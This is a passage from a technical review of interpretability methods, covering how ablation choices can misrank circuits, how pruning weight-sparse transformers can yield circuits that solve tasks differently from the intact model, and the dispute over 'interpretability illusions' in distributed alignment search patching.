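A made-up network shows how this can reverse a ranking. It chooses between two names by adding points from two components, M and W, and the total is its logit difference. M reads a signal G, which is 1 on every prompt, and gives 2 × G points to the right name. W gives 1 point to the right name on 80% of prompts and to the wrong name on the rest. The total is always 3 or 1 in favour of the right name, so the network is never wrong.

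Now compare a circuit containing only M with one containing only W. Suppose that under resampling, an excluded component's points are equally likely to go to either name.

| Circuit | Right answers, resampling | KL score, resampling | KL score, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| W | 50% | −0.60 | −0.23 |

Resampling leaves G at 1, because G is also 1 in every donor prompt. Zero ablation sets G to 0, and M, once recomputed, contributes nothing. W doesn't take G as an input, so its output doesn't change and it gets the higher score. Yet M, unlike W, is enough on its own to get every answer right in the intact network.

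*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) had described much the same problem. Replacing an activation can delete information that the network needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also "spoof" later components by feeding them information that is false or that conflicts with their other inputs. In the example, G carries no information about the prompt, so setting it to 0 deletes none, and all the damage comes from spoofing.

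Li and Janson propose replacing each ablated activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. For the circuit with only M, that constant would be close to G's usual value of 1. On name completion, they found that ablating a typical component this way did 17.7% as much damage as resampling it and 11.1% as much as setting it to zero. Under the usual ablations, a search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less error than the published name-completion circuit, but with their method, the best circuit of the same size as the published one had only 29% less. They count this in their method's favour, assuming that the careful manual analysis behind the published circuit had found the important components. However, constants fitted to keep performance high could also help the retained components do the task in a way the network normally doesn't.

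*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution, but this can be harmless, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

### Putting some of the original signals back

If replaced signals cause a misranking, restoring some of them should correct it. In the made-up network, restoring G to 1 raises M's score under zero ablation from −0.42 to −0.04 and leaves W's at −0.23, so M now ranks above W.

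Geng and colleagues tried this on 100 misranked pairs of discovered or reference circuits. They selected only pairs where the loss in Q was at least 0.5 points and the score ranked the worse circuit higher on both the validation and the test prompts. The average loss was 3.36 points. Half the pairs came from the language-model tasks and half from the built networks. Fifty were misranked under resampling, 25 under mean ablation and 25 under zero ablation. They finished selecting pairs before they began searching for repairs.

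For each pair, they grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them. They then restored the signals that the connections in 80% of the groups carry in the intact network on the same prompt, leaving the other replacements in place. They tried ten such selections on the validation prompts, then ten each at 40, 20, 10 and 5%. If an earlier selection had corrected the order, they chose the smaller ones from within it. Any selection that corrected the order on the validation prompts then had to do so again, unchanged, on the test prompts.

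This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The first successful selection at that level typically involved one receiving component and 17 connections.

The success on new prompts is good evidence that the replaced signals affected the order of these pairs, but weaker evidence that restoring signals tends to favour the better circuit. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and an attempt only had to swap two circuits to succeed. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not check how often the same procedure would spoil a ranking that was already right. If it often did, we would conclude that restoration shuffles the order rather than correcting it. The results at 80% are especially hard to interpret because both circuits receive most of the intact network's signals, so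 both scores approach the maximum and a tiny gap can decide the order. The 60 repairs at the 5% level are less open to this objection.

The restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues don't offer restoration as a better way to score circuits. The 96% figure applies only to the persistent failures they selected, not to misrankings in general.

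### Whether the "better" circuit is better

The case for misranking depends on Q being a reliable measure. One problem is that KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things, so they can rank circuits differently without either being wrong. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The KL divergences are 0.007 and 0.41, so the KL score ranks the first circuit far higher, even though it narrowly gets the answer wrong. That ranking is hard to call a mistake, because the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the network's.

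Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can diverge in this way, but reply that this matters only if the score leads researchers to substantially worse circuits. In defense of Q, they also point out that the ten known circuits match their networks on 97 to 100% of answers, and that Q generally falls as edits replace more of a circuit.

Under resampling, most of the losses are small. Among the misranked pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks, the median loss was one point. With 100 test prompts and three donors each, that is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Geng and colleagues counted every difference in Q and measured Q on different prompts from F, so some nearly equal circuits will have been misranked by chance. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had losses of at least five points, which are harder to attribute to chance. Among the discovered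 circuits, 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had losses that large.

Under zero ablation the losses are much larger, with a median of 14 points for the edited circuits. The rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when only the ablation changed. The circuits, the KL formula and the values of Q were the same, so a difference between the two measures can't explain the increase.

However, Q itself also depends on the choice of ablation, which limits what the zero-ablation results show. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation in the made-up network, W would have given the right answer on 80% of prompts and M would have favored neither name. W would then have counted as the better circuit, and the resampling score would have ranked the two in the wrong order. So the 53.4% shows that zero-ablation scores are a poor guide to how circuits behave under resampling, but not which ablation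 is closer to the way the network normally runs.

The built networks provide a check on these rankings because their designers know which circuit performs the task, regardless of Q. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 129 of the 180 comparisons between the known circuit and an edited version, with an average loss of 61 points. Across all fourteen tasks, resampling misranked only 81 of about 2,400 comparisons with a reference circuit, and the loss was under five points in each of those 81. This suggests that resampling is safer than zero ablation for recognizing a roughly correct circuit, though it can still err when comparing imperfect ones.

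A circuit can have a high Q without containing the mechanism. In one built network, circuits with 84 of the known circuit's 112 edges replaced still agreed with the network on 90% of answers on average. The published Docstring circuit, however, agreed with its network on only 34%, and several of the search methods found circuits that did better. Miller and colleagues had already found that this circuit does much worse when the test ablates edges by resampling, as Q does, than when it uses averages, so a low Q may reflect the test as much as the circuit. Geng and colleagues say they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to rank them by whether they match the true mechanism.

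They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a related difficulty, which is that researchers have no ground truth about which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Researchers can't determine which of two circuits is better by running the intact network, because a circuit produces its own output only after they isolate it, which requires choosing an ablation.

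## Pruned circuits that solve the task in a way the network does not

The distortion from ablation can help a circuit as well as hurt it. A search for the circuit that performs best under ablation may therefore select one whose method works only when the rest of the network is disabled. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found several such circuits while replicating a result about networks with unusually few connections.

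### Transformers with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero and a neuron can have thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person has some hope of tracing what it does. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability.

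The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks for them, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they *pruned* the model:

1. Attach an on/off switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream.
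2. Run the model on the task's prompts, replacing the activation of every switched-off node with its average over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on.
4. Report the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15.

The task loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the circuit assigns to the right answer, averaged over prompts. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86%. Unlike the faithfulness scores described earlier, this loss compares the circuit's output with the right answer, not with the network's output.

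At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

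These circuits were sufficient for their tasks by construction, since pruning stops at a chosen loss. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary, and found that performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

One circuit passed a harder test, in which it was used to predict the model's mistakes. The task was to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. In the circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. If the model does this, an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it treat a flat list as nested. It should also treat a nested list as flat if the list is long enough to dilute the average. Both predicted errors occurred, and Gao and colleagues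 confirmed the second on the unpruned model. Long nested lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori trained much smaller, two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The first was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". The second was a simplified form of name completion, and the third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori could also give a readable account of how the circuits worked.

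Drori then changed the right answers in the first task to "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when", and "is" after a male name. No story would teach a model this rule, so there should be no mechanism for pruning to find. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right.

The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, and it does suggest that a circuit's size is somewhat informative. But a 30-node circuit is still tiny, and a researcher who saw only its size and accuracy would have had little reason to doubt it.

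The search can choose from an enormous number of circuits. A two-layer model with a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, like one of Drori's, has 8,192 points where its layers read or write one of those numbers, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose 30 of them. The nonsense task requires very little in comparison, since the prompts use only ten names and the circuit only has to sort them into two groups and favour one word for each group.

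Earlier work on image recognition had shown that a network with random, untrained weights can perform well above chance once some of those weights are switched off. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) chose which weights to switch off using a mask derived from a trained copy of the network. The masked, untrained network recognised 80% of handwritten digits, where guessing would give 10%, but the same kind of mask reached only 24% on a harder set of photographs. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that learning the mask directly, as circuit pruning does, had raised the photograph score to 65.4%.

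A commenter on Drori's post compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and argued that finding one would not prove that a screw's shape gives no information about its purpose. That is a fair point, but the researcher wants to know whether training produced the circuit, and finding one through such a search is weak evidence that it did.

Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing activations outside their usual range should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible for a set of nodes chosen without regard to the score, but pruning searches for sets that score well, so it can find the rare ones whose performance improves under the distortion.

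### Attention and nodes that change their role

On the real pronoun task, Drori compared a pruned circuit's internals with the same parts of the intact model. The circuit used a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name, as expected for a task that depends on the name. It does this by comparing a *query* computed at the last position with a *key* computed at each earlier one. Pruning had removed every query and key node from the circuit, so all the comparisons came out equal and the head attended uniformly to the whole sentence.

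The circuit still worked because the head's *value* nodes, which hold the information it copies, were strongly active on names and hardly active anywhere else. Averaging over the whole sentence therefore gave much the same result as attending to the name. Someone who relied on the circuit would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference where this head attends. If they forced the intact head to attend to another word, it would no longer read the name's information.

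Pruning changed what other nodes responded to. One node in the simplified name-completion circuit was negative on female names, whereas in the intact model it was positive on male names. The discrepancy is fairly mild, because the node is apparently higher for male names in both cases and so separates the same two groups. However, a label based on the pruned activations would misdescribe what the node does in the intact model.

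Two other examples are harder to justify. In the pruned model, one node's final activation was positive only when the first name was female, and it lowered the logit for "him", but in the intact model that activation did not depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question, so it could not have helped the model choose the punctuation.

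This is the context distortion that Geng and colleagues described, but here the pruning algorithm could adjust its choice of nodes to exploit it.

The necessity test that Gao and colleagues used would catch some of these failures. It should reject the nonsense circuit, because the intact model does not do the nonsense task and so has no performance to lose. But it may not detect that a node plays a different role in the circuit than in the intact model, because removing a node that the intact model needs hurts performance whatever the node does in the circuit.

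### Two rules that agree on every pruning prompt

The simplified name-completion task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the right continuation is the pronoun that matches the first name, here "him". Drori pruned only on sentences where the two names had opposite genders. On these, a circuit can get the right answer by either of two rules:

- **First-name rule:** give the pronoun that matches the first name.
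- **Second-name rule:** give the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

The rules come apart when both names have the same gender. The last two sentences below are of that kind.

| Sentence | Right answer | First-name rule | Second-name rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | him | her |
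| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | her | him |

For this test, Drori used a model with a residual stream 3,072 numbers wide. When only "him" and "her" were compared, the intact model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying the starting values of the switches and the order of the prompts, and discarded runs with a loss of 0.15 or more. The remaining 77 circuits all did well on the sentences used for pruning.

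On same-gender sentences, many of the 77 pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero because they followed the second-name rule. Others generalised better, although every run used the same model, task and settings.

A probability near zero for the right pronoun means that the circuit assigned nearly all the probability to the opposite one. If the circuit had reproduced only part of what the network does, for example because pruning lost some information about the first name, its probability for the right pronoun would have drifted towards 50%. As an explanation, the circuit implies that the model will say "her" after "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", but the model usually says "him". The circuits' scores on the pruning sentences did not reveal this difference, because both rules score well on those sentences.

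The test also avoids one of the difficulties in ranking circuits. Drori compared the prediction with the intact model's behaviour on ordinary sentences, and measuring that behaviour doesn't require choosing an ablation. The choice of ablation still affects the circuit's output, but that output is what the researcher proposed as an account of the model.

Drori concludes that the model must have been using the first-name rule. The figures do show that this rule dominates, but they leave room for a small contribution from the other. Suppose the first name adds an amount *a* to the logit difference in favour of the right pronoun. The second name adds *b* on opposite-gender sentences, where it points to the right answer, and subtracts *b* on same-gender ones. Treating the two averages as if they came from typical sentences gives

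a + b = log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

a − b = log(0.81/0.19) = 1.45

so *a* is 1.77 and *b* is 0.32. Other things could explain the gap between 89% and 81%, but if this is roughly right, the pruned circuit may consist of a real but minor pathway. By itself, that pathway would give the right pronoun a probability of only 58% on the pruning sentences. To reach a loss of 0.15, its signal would have to become nearly six times stronger.

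### How layer normalisation can amplify a small circuit

In transformers, *layer normalisation* can produce this kind of amplification. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size before each layer reads it, and again before the network computes the final logits. In an intact network this keeps the numbers in a convenient range. Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the stream, which makes the divisor smaller, so the division scales up whatever remains.

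Suppose that many nodes in the intact network each contribute a little to the right answer, and that the circuit keeps only a tenth of the total:

| | Signal for the right answer | Size of the stream | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Circuit | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Circuit with the original divisor | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

The circuit contains a tenth of the signal but looks as strong as the whole network. The pruning method used by Gao and colleagues ends by fitting a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, which could have a similar effect. They write that it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

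To remove the amplification, Drori *froze* the divisors by recording them from the intact model and using them in the pruned model on the same sentences. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, which suggests that rescaling was much of the reason they had seemed so small.

On the same-gender test, freezing made the circuits generalise better in the model of width 3,072 but worse in a smaller model of width 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck may have played a part. The pruning settings came from a single search for each model and task, and all 100 runs shared them, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run. Drori still thinks that freezing is the right practice, but it doesn't make a circuit faithful on its own, because both rules fit the pruning sentences whether or not the divisors are frozen.

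In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) used a similar safeguard for image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and then used learned masks to find a circuit for each class of image. The divisor in each circuit could not fall below its value in the full model. Without this limit, the circuits of the model with 90% of its weights removed looked too small compared with the others.

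Zhang also fitted each circuit to the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so that a circuit gained nothing by correcting the model's mistakes. The comparison included only circuits that matched their models equally well. Under these conditions, the sparse models had no advantage. Circuits in the original dense model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those in four sparse versions were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who trained their models to be sparse from the start, but it shows that the extraction method can affect which model appears to have the simpler circuits.

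Fitting a pruned circuit to the model's decisions would rule out Drori's nonsense task, because the model never gives the nonsense answers. It would not have separated the two pronoun rules, because they give the same answer on every opposite-gender sentence. Adding same-gender sentences would separate them, but a researcher has to think of the second rule to know to add them.

Some evidence also favours learned masks. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, which damaged its recognition of many classes, and then restored only the weights in one class's circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did. With the safeguards in place, the circuits evidently contained parts that their classes depended on, though the test doesn't show what those parts compute.

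### How far the replication reaches

Drori's models had two layers and about half a million to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and they were trained on simple stories. Most of the models in the original study had eight layers and were trained on code. The original study's bracket-counting circuit also passed a test that many of Drori's circuits failed, because it correctly predicted how the unpruned model would behave on unusual inputs. But Gao and colleagues chose that circuit for its apparent simplicity, interpreted it by hand and removed redundant parts, which took about a day per circuit. Its success is good evidence for their explanation of that circuit, but it is less informative about circuits that come straight from the pruning algorithm.

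The most important difference is in how the two studies ablated nodes. Gao and colleagues replaced switched-off nodes with their averages, while Drori set them to zero after finding that this usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. The four failures therefore show that this kind of pruning can produce unfaithful circuits under zero ablation, but they don't establish how often that happened in the original study.

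Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which their circuits did not fully pass. Drori criticises only the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Drori recommends finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to optimise it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

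Drori tried one such measure, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that the circuit included. A node counted as important if ablating it alone raised the task loss. Every circuit scored badly, but Drori was not convinced that the circuits were at fault, because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep other activations in their normal range. Another commenter had seen similar failures in related work and proposed having an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate to make the circuit fail.

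Later studies still use the two original tests. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid sparse training by rewriting an existing model's weight matrices as products of sparse ones. They look for circuits among the resulting units, mean-ablate either the chosen units or the rest, and measure the effect on new prompts for the same tasks. Using new prompts guards against circuits that work only on particular ones, but it would not reveal a second-name rule if the new prompts also always paired names of opposite gender.

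It is also unclear whether a circuit in a sparse model reveals much about dense models, as Gao and colleagues hope. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each version's circuits. The overlap (shared heads divided by all heads in either list) was 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had listed tied heads in the same fixed order for both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

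### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse training without pruning a model for a task. They set a single weight to zero, left everything else in place, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

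To check a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the reverse, putting the weight back only where the rule did not apply, and called the share restored the *inverse*. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose that restoring a weight where its rule applies recovers 90% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 20%. The score is then 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75. A rule also had to apply at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover all of the loss. For the "import" weight, restoring it where its rule applied recovered 100% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovered 0%.

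The strictest version of the test scored each rule on ten new text samples and required it to pass reliably on average. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. This supports sparse training, and Drori's results don't weaken that support, because nobody searched for a combination of weights that performs well together, and removing one weight disturbs the model far less than removing nearly all its nodes.

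However, the rules explain less than a circuit is meant to. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, a rule that a weight matters at "import" does not show which next words the weight makes more likely. The new samples also came from the same kind of text as the ones used to write the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether the rules would hold on a different kind of text, the sort of change that exposed the second-name rule.

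## A patched direction that works through an unused pathway

Some searches leave the network intact instead of pruning it, and look for a direction in its activations that carries some piece of information, such as which of two names came first. Such a search can also exploit the intervention used to score it, by finding a direction that changes the output exactly as an explanation predicts even though the network may never use that direction in normal runs. Researchers still disagree about whether such a finding is an illusion.

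### Patching along one direction

If an activation is a list of d numbers, each weighted combination of them corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space. To patch only the quantity stored along one direction, a researcher describes the direction by a list v of d weights whose squares add up to 1, and computes

patched activation = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Here h_base and h_source are the activations on the base and source inputs. The product v · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by the matching weight in v. The patched activation has the source's value along v and keeps the base's value along every direction perpendicular to v. If all of v's weight is on one neuron, this is ordinary patching of that neuron.

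*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds the direction by gradient descent:

1. Choose a location in the network and a variable of the proposed algorithm, and work out what the algorithm would answer for each base–source pair if the variable took its source value.
2. Patch along a starting direction and let the network finish its computation.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the direction to make the predicted answer more probable. The usual loss is the cross-entropy for that answer.
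4. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the final direction on new pairs.

The method can also learn several perpendicular directions at once. Either way, the loss depends only on the network's final answer, so it does not favor directions that the network uses over ones that merely work when patched.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A patch along a direction succeeds only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and later parts of the network respond to the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts: a *causally disconnected* part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* part, which would affect the output but never varies in normal runs. The patch carries some of the variation in the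 disconnected part into the dormant part.

Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as follows:

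1. The base has the value 1/√2 along this direction and the source has 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to the base.
3. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patched output equals the source input for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But the third unit still holds 1, and the extra 4 in the output comes entirely from the second unit, which is 0 in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because the patch creates a variable while seeming to locate an existing one.

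### Name completion through an idle layer

To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues returned to name completion in GPT-2 small. The signal that steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name comes from attention heads in layers 7 and 8, and mostly indicates whether that name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal, then patched along it between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

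At the last token, they searched the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry the signal, and the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Any direction in that space therefore splits into a *readable* part, which affects the output, and an *unreadable* part, which does not.

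The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit. The last column gives the share of patches that made the model output the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were absent from training.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
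|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. The learned direction also lost most of its effect without its unreadable part, even though that part has no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the part that three of the Name Mover Heads cannot read. The heads that produce the position signal also write to this direction. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS found a genuine representation in the residual stream and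 an illusory one in the MLP.

They then repeated the search, this time computing the patch in an MLP with random weights and adding the resulting change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. The patch's success therefore seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer has learned.

A wider search gave a similar result. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the real MLP reduced the logit difference by 62% and changed 13% of answers. Splitting the subspace's directions into readable and unreadable parts and patching all of them reduced the logit difference by only 17% and changed 2% of answers.

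Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such an MLP reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the signal even if it does nothing useful with it, and some of that variation doesn't affect the MLP's output. The MLP's output weights can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one that the later component reads. Combining a neuron direction that carries the unused variation with one that writes to the later component gives a direction that works when patched.

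### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The other experiment was on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the conference version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe using 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained an MLP direction so that patching it from one prompt into the other would change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" was meant to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

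Patching along the learned directions often changed the answer, but patching along only their readable parts did not, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the unreadable part and about 0.4 with the readable part, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Most of the variation the patch relied on was thus in the part that the layer's output weights ignore.

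This may explain a puzzle about model editing. A method called ROME changes a fact permanently by altering the output weights W of one MLP:

W_new = W + a bᵀ

The list b determines how strongly each activation triggers the change, and the list a determines what the layer adds to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues found that ROME can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

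Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one MLP direction, there is an edit of this form that gives the same MLP output at the patched token. On the fact pairs, the differences between the model's predictions under the patch and under the edit were negligible. They also approximated ROME's own edits with interventions along a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. Without the unreadable part, however, none of these interventions closed more than 0.1% of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1.

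An edit is meant to change the network, so one that uses a dormant pathway still succeeds. But its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They object that the proposed test, which keeps only the readable part of a direction, would also reject directions that everyone considers genuine. Several of them had developed DAS, including Atticus Geiger, who also co-authored the conference version of the paper they criticise.

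In the copying network, the supposedly genuine direction is (0, 0, 1), which patches the third unit alone. The readable part of any direction in this network is parallel to the output weights (0, 2, 1). For (0, 0, 1), it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only this part in the patching formula raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect. The same calculation gives a higher output, 2.6, for the suspect direction.

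The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which the hidden state varies in normal runs, makes the objection stronger still. Patching along it reproduces the source's hidden state exactly, and yet it does worst on the test:

| Direction | Patched hidden state | Output | Output with readable part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 |

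Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the geometry of activations. The directions in which activations vary across inputs can overlap with directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a large part of a faithful representation can have no downstream effect. They agree that directions like the one in the layer-8 MLP will be common, but consider them a property of distributed representations.

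The figures of 1.8 and 2.6 depend on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, turns all three readable parts into (0, 2, 1)/√5, and every patch then gives 5. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but say, incorrectly, that it would make the genuine direction look even worse. The suspect direction passes the rescaled test along with the others, so neither version of the test separates it from the genuine one. This supports the reply's broader point about the toy network, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 readable dimensions instead of one.

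Which directions in the toy network count as disconnected or dormant also depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that after a suitable rotation, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the axis that carries x, and the other two axes become disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues describe the network as containing more than one copy of x, as in the sum x − x + x. Patching the first copy from an input where x = 5 into one where x = 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the suspect direction is one of two signals that normally cancel, and the patch reveals it by changing only that signal.

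Wu and colleagues also think the experiments on real models are weak. The highest IIA for the MLP in the original table was 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets about 91% of the sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own replication, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can leave the model's answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

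They object even more strongly to the fact experiment, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to force one particular answer. It could fit a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

### How much of the dispute remains

The criticism of the fact experiment is fair if the aim is to find out how GPT-2 XL represents locations. But the directions still show that an intervention on the layer can change a single fact that the layer did not store, and ROME edits single facts.

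The low IIA is a good reason not to claim that the MLP contains the position variable, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled here. But it doesn't show that the patch had no effect. The average logit difference on these sentences was about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, a much larger change than in the example with 0.505.

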